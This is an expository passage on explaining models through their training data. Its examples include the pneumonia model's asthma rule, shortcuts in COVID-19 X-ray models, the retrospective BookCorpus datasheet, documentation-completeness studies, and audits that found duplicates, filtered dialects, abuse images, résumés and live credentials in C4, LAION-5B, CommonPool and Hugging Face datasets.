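The asthma graph shows a doctor that the model gave an asthma patient a low risk because it subtracts something from the risk of anyone with asthma. This explains the model's decision, but not why the model learned the association. Explaining that requires the training data, in which asthma patients died less often, apparently because of intensive care.

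Neither explanation could replace the other. Someone who knew about the intensive care given to asthma patients still could not tell whether a given model had learned the pattern, because the model might have ignored the asthma column or offset its effect with something else. Someone who saw only the graph might have mistaken the pattern for a medical discovery.

The intensive care story explains how the labels arose, so it belongs to the history of the data even if no document recorded it. Whether it counts as explaining the data is debatable, because it is a fact about medicine, and a datasheet wouldn't normally describe how hospitals treat every illness in the dataset.

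Ambrosino and colleagues did give a more general warning that a model trained only on inpatients learns who is likely to die in hospital, not who would be safe at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption needed to infer one from the other, that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. This assumption could fail for patients with asthma. The researchers knew about the weakness in their data, but they needed a readable rule to identify a group of patients it might harm.

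Even with both explanations, the doctor wouldn't know what would happen to this patient at home. In the invented hospital, the ward's 20% death rate doesn't settle how dangerous it is to withhold intensive care, because doctors may have sent only the mildest asthma cases to the ward. If so, the other 900 would have died at an even higher rate without intensive care. A ward also has nurses and oxygen, so its death rate is a poor guide to the risk of staying at home.

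This makes the model harder to repair than it looks. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. For the 82-year-old above, deleting the term gives a risk of 11.9%, while changing it from −0.30 to +0.30 gives 15.4%. We can't tell from the records which is closer to the true risk. Being able to edit the model is an advantage, but the new number comes from medical judgment.

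Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would give the clearest evidence, but Cooper and colleagues rejected this as unethical because some severely ill people would have to stay at home. They proposed instead giving a randomly chosen group of doctors access to the model's predictions, withholding them from the rest, and comparing how the two groups' patients did.

The project also got better data. The 2005 study used 2,287 patients from five medical institutions, including people treated at home. Its label was a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, respiratory or cardiac arrest, or shock. The old label did not distinguish a patient who nearly died and was saved by intensive care from one who had never been in danger. The change mattered because 57% of the dire outcomes among the test patients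 did not include death. To estimate the model's benefits, Cooper and colleagues still had to assume that patients it would send home would have had the same outcomes there. They acknowledged that their assumptions almost certainly did not hold exactly.

### COVID-19 X-rays

While the pneumonia records left out a treatment, many of the datasets used to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays had a problem with the source of their images. Early in the pandemic there were few X-rays of people with the disease, so researchers often took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the lettering technicians put on the images, then predicted the label. A model could do well by recognising the collection without learning anything about COVID-19.

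DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether models did this. They built a model representative of those in dozens of papers, then varied it slightly to produce hundreds of versions, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*. The models did well on images held back from the collections they had trained on. Their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere, which were meant to represent new hospitals, according to an announcement by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that doesn't give the scores.

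To see what the models were using, the team made saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output. These often highlighted the left and right markers, the corners of the image or the patient's diaphragm, sometimes as well as the lungs and sometimes instead of them. The team also used generative adversarial networks, which can redraw a negative X-ray to look like a positive one so that researchers can see what changes. Together, the methods suggested that the models were using text markers and patient positioning, both of which varied between collections. Janizek warned that a model can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problem becomes clear only over many.

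A pattern like this is a shortcut, meaning it predicts the label in the training data, but not for the reason the designers intended. DeGrave and colleagues worked in the opposite order from the pneumonia project. They suspected a problem because they knew how the data had been assembled, then used explanations of the models to look for it. A sentence about where the images came from would have given readers enough reason to distrust the published accuracy, but it would not have identified the lettering or the positioning as the cues.

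However, knowing the sources can give false reassurance. The team trained other models on images from a single region, which should have had fewer such differences, but their performance on outside images dropped similarly.

Testing on outside data exposed the X-ray shortcuts, but it could easily have missed the asthma rule. Another hospital that also sent its asthma patients to intensive care would have had similar death rates, so the model would have passed. Its predictions would have failed only when doctors changed treatment because of them.

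DeGrave thought clinical use of the COVID-19 models was rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether the hospitals used it on patients or only for research.

### Shortcuts since then

*Beyond Classification* (September 2026), a paper on models that divide an image into patches, still describes shortcuts as a critical failure mode in medical imaging. It warns that such a model could give the right diagnosis while its overall summary of the image has little to do with the diseased area.

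Researchers have now found many more shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the make of an MRI scanner, pen marks that surgeons draw on skin, and chest drains. Doctors often insert a chest drain, a tube, to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that detects the tube identifies people whom doctors have already diagnosed. As with asthma, treatment has affected the data. The paper also discusses cues that people can't see, including traces of a patient's age, sex or race. These cues are a problem for saliency maps, because a map that highlights the lungs looks reassuring even if the model is responding to something else in the same pixels.

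Some newer methods use explanations to change the model. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* uses such maps in training to push the model towards the medically relevant parts of the image. *RoentMod* adds synthetic signs of disease to a patient's existing chest X-ray while keeping the rest of the anatomy, which helps researchers find and correct shortcuts. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports on software that checks the datasets themselves for bias.

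*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) emphasises that a suspicious pattern in a dataset doesn't prove that a model uses it. The review describes an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a large model for microscope images of tissue. A simple program could identify which hospital an image came from using UNI's internal description of the image, with an AUC of 0.948. When Zhang altered the descriptions to hide the hospital, that AUC fell to 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of that ability did not depend on knowing the hospital.

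The small loss could mean that UNI had been using a shortcut, or that Zhang's method removed some real medical information. A hospital may prepare its slides in a distinctive way and also receive the most severe cases by referral from other hospitals. The review warns that such differences between hospitals can reflect how common or severe a disease is, as well as irrelevant details of the images. To tell which explanation is right, someone would need to know how each hospital got its patients.

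## BookCorpus and the datasheet written after the fact

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset should come with written answers to a standard list of questions about the data. For example, someone assembling a collection of tissue images can ask each hospital how it gets its patients and write down the answer in minutes, but finding that out ten years later may be impossible.

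"Datasheets for Datasets" took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish a datasheet for even the simplest component, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In theory, all capacitors follow the same mathematical model, but real ones deviate from it in small ways that may be harmless in one circuit and serious in another, so an engineer checks the datasheet before choosing one. Datasets also end up in systems that their makers never saw. The analogy is weaker for testing. International standards specify how to test a capacitor, but there is no equivalent test of whether a collection of novels is representative, so readers of a dataset's datasheet often have to trust the maker's claims.

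The datasheet's questions fall into seven groups, which roughly follow a dataset from the decision to create it to its maintenance. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer each group at the matching stage, while they could still change their plans. Datasheets would mainly serve developers choosing a dataset, but policymakers, consumer advocates and the people described in the data might also benefit. Researchers have since tried datasheets rewritten for lay users, and some laws now require public summaries of training data.

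### A dataset with six statistics

BookCorpus predates datasheets. Researchers from the University of Toronto and MIT presented it in 2015 in a project to match scenes in films with passages in the corresponding books. They needed a lot of prose to train their program, so they downloaded free books of more than 20,000 words from Smashwords, a website for self-published ebooks. Their paper described the collection in one short paragraph and six statistics, including the number of books (11,038) and words (about 985 million).

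Other researchers later trained more than 30 language models on BookCorpus, including OpenAI's early GPT models and Google's BERT. These models learn by predicting words in a text.

Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote the missing datasheet for BookCorpus. By then the dataset's makers had stopped distributing the files and, on their web page, told visitors to collect their own version from Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent got the files through a security hole in the makers' website and reported the hole. The word and sentence counts matched the published ones exactly, so the files were probably the original data or something very close to it. It is less certain that BERT's developers used the same version.

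Here is one question from each group, paraphrased, with the answer for BookCorpus:

| Group | Question | Answer for BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did someone make the dataset? | To help match films with books |
| Composition | How many items does it contain? | 7,185 different books, not 11,038 |
| Collection | Did the people concerned consent? | No |
| Cleaning and labelling | Did the makers keep the raw data? | Unknown |
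| Uses | What have people used it for? | More than 30 language models, among other things |
| Distribution | How can people get it? | Only as versions that others have re-created |
| Maintenance | Is there a list of corrections? | No |

### Thousands of extra copies

The published total of 11,038 was correct as a count of files, but many of the files were copies of the same books:

| Copies of each book | Different books | Files |
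|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,255 | 4,255 |
| 2 | 2,101 | 4,202 |
| 3 | 741 | 2,223 |
| 4 | 82 | 328 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 7,185 | 11,038 |

About 35% of the files were extra copies, probably because the dataset has a folder for each of 16 genres and some books belonged to several.

A model trained on all the files processes a book with five copies five times as often as a book with one. This might help explain why a model can recite a passage from one novel but not from another. Bandy and Vincent point out that C4, a later dataset of web pages, includes only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage. They did not test whether the duplicates in BookCorpus had affected any model.

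One test would be to give a model the opening lines of many books and see whether it continues them word for word more often when the training data contained several copies of the book. But those books might be easier to predict for another reason, such as formulaic plots. Training a second model without the duplicates and comparing the two would give better evidence.

If a model reproduced a love scene word for word, feature attribution would score the words in the prompt but wouldn't show that the scene appeared five times in the training data. The table of copies doesn't show that any model ever reproduced text in this way.

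### Romance novels

Romance made up 26.1% of the files in BookCorpus, compared with 16.0% of the books that Bandy and Vincent found on Smashwords in April 2021. BookCorpus has little nonfiction, which may explain some of this gap.

In another way, the comparison understates the skew, because the 26.1% is a share of files and the 16.0% is a share of different books. Copies of a book had the same filename, and a folder can't contain two files with the same name, so the 2,880 files in the romance folder must all be different books, which is 40% of the 7,185. The figures for smaller genres also need care. Vampire books were 5.4% of BookCorpus and 0.0% of Smashwords in 2021, which more likely reflects a change in the site's categories than a real drop in vampire books.

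The skew might help explain why a model turns an innocent prompt into a sex scene or repeats stereotypes about men and women. As an example, Bandy and Vincent cite a BookCorpus novel that Smashwords tags "alpha male" and "submissive female". They also found that about 1.3% of sentences in BookCorpus contained a word from a common list of obscene terms, though some of these words were only mild swearing. These are plausible causes, but Bandy and Vincent don't test them. Stereotypes are also common in other writing, and Google trained BERT on Wikipedia too. Someone would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the romance folder to find out how much the novels mattered.

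Results from BOLD, a set of prompts for measuring bias in generated text, suggested that some models trained on BookCorpus favoured Christianity. This seems to fit the books on Smashwords, of which 2,671 were about Christianity and 1,305 about Islam. However, BookCorpusOpen, a 2020 re-creation of the dataset, had 154 books about Christianity and 229 about Islam. Bandy and Vincent had no subject information for BookCorpus itself, and a book about a religion may be hostile to it. So nobody could yet say whether the books explained the models' behaviour.

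### Copyright notices

Smashwords authors had made their books free to read, but many had not allowed others to redistribute them. A sentence telling readers who hadn't bought the book to buy their own copy appeared 788 times in BookCorpus, and another forbidding redistribution for any purpose appeared 111 times. These are counts of sentences, so a book with several copies in the dataset may have contributed more than once.

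Bandy and Vincent conclude that distributing BookCorpus violated the copyright restrictions on many of the books, but they leave the details to copyright experts. They matched 2,680 of the books to current listings and found that 406 now cost money. Authors who changed their minds about giving their books away had no way to withdraw them from the dataset, although charging for a book later doesn't make the original download improper. One author told *The Guardian* that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

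The repeated notices might explain why a model inserts a copyright warning into a story, which would be easy to check, though the paper doesn't. Apart from that, this finding explains little about how a model behaves, since two models could give identical outputs even if only one developer had permission to use the books. But it matters to the books' writers and to any company that might have to answer to them, and no explanation of a model's decisions would have uncovered it.

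### What the makers might have written

If the Toronto and MIT team had completed a datasheet in 2015, they would presumably have reported 11,038 books, the number in their paper. They also described the writers in that paper as "yet unpublished", although the writers had published their books on Smashwords and many earned money from sales.

Critics of dataset documentation worry that documentation written late can make a series of improvised decisions look planned, because its writers usually want people to use and admire their dataset. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

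Gebru and colleagues also saw how interests affect the answers. When they tested their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped separately. They therefore spread these questions among the other groups. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about compliance with factual ones. But they acknowledge that an honest datasheet can create legal risks for the organisation behind it. A full answer about BookCorpus's licences would have come close to an admission of wrongdoing.

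A datasheet's fixed list of questions makes omissions visible. A reader can see that six statistics don't adequately describe a dataset by comparing them with a list that includes a question about consent. Bandy and Vincent had to write "unknown" for when the BookCorpus team collected the books, which members did the work and how they were paid. As outsiders, they had no reason to make the dataset look good and could count its duplicate books, but they couldn't recover decisions that nobody had written down.

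Outsiders also make mistakes when they write a datasheet. Bandy and Vincent estimate that BookCorpus had about 3,490 authors, but their calculation uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185. The corrected estimate is about 3,200. They also give the number of books that are no longer free as 438 in one place and 406 in another. Readers can spot these errors because the datasheet includes the calculation and both figures.

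A list of questions is also less help with problems its writers didn't foresee. The genre comparison, for example, came from a question that Bandy and Vincent added to the standard list. One standard question is whether a sample represents the larger set it came from, but a dataset's maker could answer that without thinking about romance novels.

### Other formats

Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in 2018. These put more emphasis on the people involved, including the native language and social background of those who label the text. According to *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020), data statements reduce the risk of emergent bias, which appears when people use a system in a setting its designers didn't have in mind. A data statement for BookCorpus would have drawn attention to who the novelists were, which the dataset doesn't record.

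*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) presents a standard display modelled on food labels. Its creators considered datasheets more subjective and wanted to focus on measurable facts. That approach could have helped with BookCorpus, because a program that looked for identical files would have found nearly all the copies without relying on what the dataset's makers believed.

In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) of Google treated documentation as a product that has to suit its users. Their cards are structured summaries for the various people who deal with a dataset over its life, and the paper draws on experience with more than 20 cards.

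*Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a machine-readable format for describing datasets. It builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing web content, so search engines can find the datasets wherever they are hosted. Common machine learning tools can also load them directly (*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, 2024). An extension adds fields for details such as bias, personal information and who labelled the data.

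*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700,000 datasets now have Croissant descriptions. Websites generate many of them automatically from the data files. These descriptions give the names and types of the columns, but not where the data came from or whether anyone consented. To get more of this missing information, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors submitting datasets in 2026 to complete the extension.

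### Which fields people complete

A fixed list of questions is useful only if people try to answer them. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) searched the download pages of 100 popular datasets for answers to a list of questions based largely on those in the datasheet. They first published the work in 2023, so it doesn't reflect recent changes.

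| Information | Share of datasets that had it |
|---|---|
| Previous uses | 95% |
| Number of items | 90% |
| Licence or terms of use | 79% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How people collected the data | 53% |
| Cleaning and labelling | 39% |
| When people collected the data | 19% |
| Consent (38 datasets about people) | 5% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| List of corrections | 0% |

Dataset makers mostly described what their datasets were good for and left out how they had made them. The table measures only whether information was present, so BookCorpus's figure of 11,038 would have counted as complete for the number of items, one of the most commonly completed fields.

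A website's design also greatly affects what gets documented. Of the 50 datasets from Hugging Face and UCI, 48 had links to papers or systems that used them, compared with none of the 50 from Kaggle and OpenML. Rondina and colleagues attribute contrasts like this to whether a site's form has a place for the information.

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) is the largest early study of how people use such a form. It covers Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, which suggests five sections for each "dataset card". In March 2023, 58.2% of the site's 24,065 datasets had a card, but nearly half of the cards were blank. Among the cards with any text, 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had some content in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets with no downloads.

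Even in the 100 most popular cards, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1% of the words. In their discussion, Yang and colleagues write that only about 2% of cards contain this section, and Arda and colleagues repeat a similar figure. That can't be right if 7.9% of even the least popular cards had all five sections. Across the whole site, makers often left the section empty, but those who filled it in wrote about 98 words.

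*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found that 71.1% of the more than one million datasets on Hugging Face in September 2026 had a card. The study did not check how many cards were blank, so the improvement since 2023 may be smaller than it looks.

Another 2026 study, Kapitsaki's *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain*, examined the contents of the cards for 11,682 datasets with at least 500 downloads each. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, only 3.47% of these datasets described their source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. The shares across the whole site are probably even lower, because Kapitsaki excluded datasets without cards and those with few downloads.

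Research papers are more informative than the cards. Arda and colleagues found that papers about 602 datasets covered, on average, 64% of the 30 Croissant fields studied. Over 90% discussed limitations, while fewer than 25% gave the dates of collection. An AI model labelled 500 of the papers without human review, so the exact figures are uncertain, and datasets with papers are likely to be better documented anyway. Even so, the difference is large. Dataset makers may write about limitations for a paper's reviewers and then not copy them to the download page.

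AI could do the copying, but Arda and colleagues found it unreliable. The best of the 24 systems they compared, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.709 out of 1. The systems also tended to fill in fields for which the paper had no information. In a field such as bias, this would attribute to the dataset's makers a statement they never made, and hide an omission that a fixed list is supposed to expose. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Gebru and colleagues opposed automation because answering the questions by hand makes people think about what they are doing while they can still change it.

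In *The Operationalization Gap*, Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues (2026) audited 29,000 dataset descriptions to see whether they indicated who was responsible for the data, where it came from and how to trace it. Descriptions that indicated all three were extremely rare overall, and still uncommon for datasets that people had used to train models.

A user who starts from a model may not find the dataset's card. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face listed their training datasets in the site's metadata. For the rest, someone puzzled by an output would have to identify the training data before looking for a datasheet.

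## Searching web-scale datasets: C4, LAION-5B and CommonPool

Even someone who identifies a model's training data may find too much of it to read, as with the text behind GPT-3. C4, the collection of web pages on which Google trained its T5 language models, has 365 million documents. At one minute per document, a person would need about 3,000 working years to read them. Looking at every image in CommonPool for one second, without breaks, would take about 400 years.

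Both datasets come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large part of the public web. Their makers wrote software to select from those copies, and nobody has looked at most of what it selected. A dataset audit has to rely on software too, with people checking small parts of the results.

### Counting and searching

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents tools for counting and searching the contents of a dataset. The counting program goes through every document and tallies a property such as its length or the website it came from. The search program uses an index, like the one at the back of a book, to find every document that contains a given phrase. The team used these tools to run 16 analyses on ten datasets totaling more than 35 terabytes.

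The program converts each document into a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the text. Identical documents have identical hashes, so the program finds duplicates by looking for repeated hashes. Comparing the texts themselves would take more than 800 gigabytes of memory for C4. Hashing misses near-copies, because changing one comma gives a document a new hash. About half of the documents were duplicates in both RedPajama, a text dataset, and LAION-2B-en, the English part of the image dataset LAION-5B. For LAION-2B-en the program compared captions, so two different photographs with the same caption counted as duplicates.

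The New York Times supplied more pages to C4 than any other website, but Google's patent site supplied the most text, so the ranking of sources depends on the unit counted.

Searching for an exact string does not work for many questions, because no single phrase appears on every insulting page or in every photograph of a passport. For these questions, auditors use a classifier, a model that labels items automatically, and check some of its labels by hand.

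### What a clean sample proves

Auditors can also draw items at random and look at them. Suppose they check n items and find no problems. If a share p of the dataset were problem items, the chance of drawing n clean ones would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest share still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If auditors check 10,000 items and find no problems, up to 0.03% of the dataset may still be problem items, or 3 million items in a dataset of 10 billion. To lower that limit to 1,000, they would have to check 30 million items and find no problems. The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every problem item they check.

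### The word filter in C4

C4 is a heavily filtered version of Common Crawl's copy of the web from April 2019. The filters removed pages that language-detection software gave less than a 99% probability of being in English, and pages with fewer than five sentences. They also removed any page containing even one word from a public list of "bad" words, which was first compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

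In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) produced versions of the dataset with and without this word filter to examine what it had removed. Text in the table is measured in tokens, here roughly words and punctuation marks.

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
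| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list removed less than 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The average document it removed was more than three times as long as the average one it kept, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

Software sorted a random 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small hand check, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The filter was right about most of these pages, but it also deleted pages on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

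Dodge and colleagues then used a classifier to estimate which variety of English each document was in:

| Variety of English | Share that the word list removed | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The filter was nearly seven times as likely to remove a document in African American English as one in White-aligned English. But restoring everything it removed would raise African American English's share of C4 only from 0.07% to about 0.11%, so the filter isn't the main reason the share is so low. The language detector may also have removed some of these documents, but the audit did not measure this. The dialect classifier is also imperfect because its developers trained it on tweets, and people write differently on web pages.

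If a model trained on C4 misunderstood a sentence in African American English, feature attribution would score the words in that sentence, but not the 30 million documents that the word-list filter removed from the dataset. Searching the finished dataset wouldn't find those documents either, so the team needed the version from before that filter.

The audit also found benchmark test data in the training data. For example, 15.5% of the reference summaries in the test set of XSum, a benchmark for summarising news articles, appeared word for word in C4. A model might reproduce some of these from memory and get the same score as if it had summarised the articles itself.

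### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B has 5.85 billion entries, each with a caption and a link to an image on the web. The nonprofit LAION built it from Common Crawl, and the developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, trained their model on parts of it. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that LAION-5B included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

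A random sample would almost certainly have missed them. LAION later gave the Stanford figure as 1,008 links, or about one in 5.8 million. An auditor would need to view about 17 million random images to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Thiel instead compared hashes of the images with databases that child-protection organisations maintain. An ordinary hash finds only exact copies, so the study also used PhotoDNA, which can recognise a known picture after small changes. Classifiers and searches for similar images found more candidates, which outside organisations verified. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the abuse images, and they reported the links for removal.

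LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December, saying that it distributed only links and had filtered out illegal content before release (LAION, 2023). It reissued the dataset as Re-LAION-5B the following August, after checking the entries against more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and further hashes from Thiel. This removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008. LAION (2024) acknowledges that the best current filters are not reliable enough on their own, and recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web obtain such hash lists.

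LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands. But the check could find only images or addresses that the organisations already knew about, and its hashes would miss altered copies. The check therefore gives no upper bound on abuse images that nobody had reported.

The withdrawal also couldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded or change the models they had trained with them. LAION urged users to delete the old version or clean it.

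### Passports and résumés in CommonPool

CommonPool, released in April 2023 as a successor to LAION-5B, has 12.8 billion entries, each with a caption and a link to an image. According to its datasheet, it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much by taking a random sample of 12.8 million entries, one in every thousand. They ran software that read the text in the images and flagged possible personal details. The software often mistook random digits for identity numbers, so people checked the flagged items that went into the counts.

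The sample included credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

The estimate for résumés, which included cover letters, came from a sequence of checks:

| Stage | Images left |
|---|---|
| Text contained a term such as "resume" or "cover letter" | 3,770 |
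| Image was still available | 3,634 |
| Document was legible and not obviously fake | 805 |
| At least three details matched a real person's online profile or a news report | 168 |

The sample was one-thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 résumés scale up to about 168,000. A count like this varies from sample to sample by roughly its square root, here 13, so an ordinary 95% interval would run from about 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues made several such estimates, which increases the chance that at least one interval is wrong, so they widened this one to between 136,000 and 200,000. The estimate is a minimum for the number of real résumés, because many of the other 637 probably belonged to people without public profiles.

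CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by blurring faces automatically. To test this, the audit ran a second face detector on 100,000 random entries. It found faces in 1,445 images where the first detector had found none, and people confirmed that 854 of these showed real human faces. Across the whole dataset, the blurring missed every face in an estimated 100 million to 119 million images. This estimate excludes faces that both detectors missed. Most of the confirmed faces were tiny, but some were clear.

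A job applicant could get a perfect explanation of why a model rejected them and still not learn that their résumé was in its training data. Explanations of the model's outputs also would not have shown that the face blurring had failed.

### Ultrasound scans and live passwords

Two 2026 audits searched for narrower kinds of private information. In *Privacy in Image Datasets*, Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find pregnancy ultrasounds in LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset of 400 million images. The classifier flagged 1,364 images, and 833 remained after the team removed duplicates and checked the rest by hand. Software found names, places, dates or phone numbers on 191 of them. Many were baby shower invitations and family photographs, which people had presumably posted for friends and relatives.

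The audit shows how hard it is to judge a classifier's errors at this scale. In testing, the classifier wrongly flagged 1.41% of the images that weren't pregnancy ultrasounds. At that rate it would have flagged more than 5 million images in LAION-400M, but it flagged only 1,364. The test images included many deliberately hard cases, such as ultrasounds of other parts of the body, so the test was a poor guide to the error rate on ordinary web pictures.

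The team also checked the 1,872 most borderline rejections from a batch of 1 million images for ultrasounds that the classifier had missed. It found none, but the classifier could still have missed many across the dataset. Even if the whole million contained no missed ultrasounds, the upper limit under the 3/n rule would be three per million, or 1,200 across the dataset, which is more ultrasounds than the audit found.

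The software that read the images made more mistakes. It reported 228 names across all 833 images. In a hand check of 200 images, 62% of the names it reported were correct, and it found 35% of the names that were there. If those rates hold for the full set, about 140 of the 228 names were correct and the images contained about 400 names.

Passwords and access keys are easier to verify, because a program can test whether they work. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes how Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face. It found 221,303 credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. One key, tied to a Brazilian lending company, was in code that someone had pasted into a chatbot. A published collection of chatbot conversations included the exchange, and others then mirrored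 it about 18 times. Truffle Security had previously found nearly 12,000 credentials and other secrets in Common Crawl itself, according to TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset*.

### Data that change or stay closed

Results also go out of date. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the image links no longer worked, although all of them had worked two years earlier. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) adds that a link may still work but lead to a different picture. Two developers who download the same dataset a year apart may therefore train on different images, and an audit may not match the images either of them used.

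*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) used an AI agent to find faults in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual web dataset whose makers could not check every language individually. The paper suggests turning an audit's findings into automatic tests that people can rerun whenever a dataset changes. These tests would catch known problems if they returned, but finding new ones would still take a new audit.

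All these audits depended on public data. Elazar and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google revealed little about what went into GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Knowing that a company used Common Crawl would not tell us what was in its training data, because the word list shows how much a filter can change a dataset. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) also distinguishes having the source data from knowing how developers selected from them.

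Researchers without access to the training data can test a model's responses to a text for signs that it trained on that text. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) combines the evidence from many passages of a book to judge whether the model trained on the book as a whole. One of its benchmarks has 105 classics published by 2021, which it assumes were in the training data, and 60 books from 2023, which it assumes were not. A method could do well on this benchmark by distinguishing classics from new books, without detecting whether the model trained on them. Such tests also need someone to name the book first, so they can't reveal contents that nobody suspected.

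### Whether the model learned it

As with BookCorpus, finding something in C4 doesn't show that it affected a model. Dodge and colleagues looked at a question-answering model built on T5, which tended to choose Jewish people in questions with a positive description and Arab people in those with a negative one. C4 had a similar pattern. In paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally charged words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This suggests that C4 may have contributed to the bias, but the model had also trained on other data, and the team says it did not show that C4 was the cause.

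The searches of LAION-5B likewise established only that the abuse images were in the dataset, although Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group thought the images were probably helping AI tools to produce harmful pictures. There is better evidence that duplicates affect models. *What Carries Forward?* cites controlled experiments in which removing duplicates reduced how much models memorised.

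Models memorise some of their training items. Hong and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers prompted Stable Diffusion with captions from its training data and got back almost identical copies of the training images. Other tools match a model's output to text in its training data. But someone whose passport is in CommonPool has reason to object even if no model learned anything from it, because anybody can download the link.

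### Openness and the people in the data

LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them and report problems, as Thiel did. The argument is partly persuasive, since outsiders can't search a company's private data in the same way. Hong and colleagues worry that their own audit may encourage developers to be more secretive, although they note that many already were.

Open datasets also expose the people in them. A photograph on a forgotten blog is public, but few strangers will come across it. Once it is in a searchable dataset, they can find it by typing a few words. LAION-5B had a search tool meant to help people find and remove their own pictures, but it worked just as well for finding pictures of other people.

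Measures meant to protect people can have the same drawback. CommonPool comes with the coordinates of every face its detector found so that the download program can blur the faces, but a user can switch off the blurring and use the coordinates to extract them. *MONET* (2026), a newer image dataset, does not blur faces. It labels images with estimates of people's age, gender and skin tone to help auditors, and its documentation asks users not to draw conclusions about individuals from these estimates. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) warns that its labels for emotional and personal stories could help someone find sensitive disclosures.

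Correcting a dataset can leak information. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 suspect links, anyone with the old dataset could have compared it with the new one and obtained a list of links to abuse images. LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, which hid the suspect ones.

Auditors can reduce the harm their own work causes. Hong and colleagues kept the images on a secure server and added false details to their published examples so that readers couldn't trace the people in them. Truffle Security withheld the names of the companies whose keys it found, and says it did not open their files.

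Restricting access is another option. Researchers who want Re-LAION-5B now have to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. This may discourage some misuse, but it also makes it harder for people with no affiliation to search the dataset for their own photographs.

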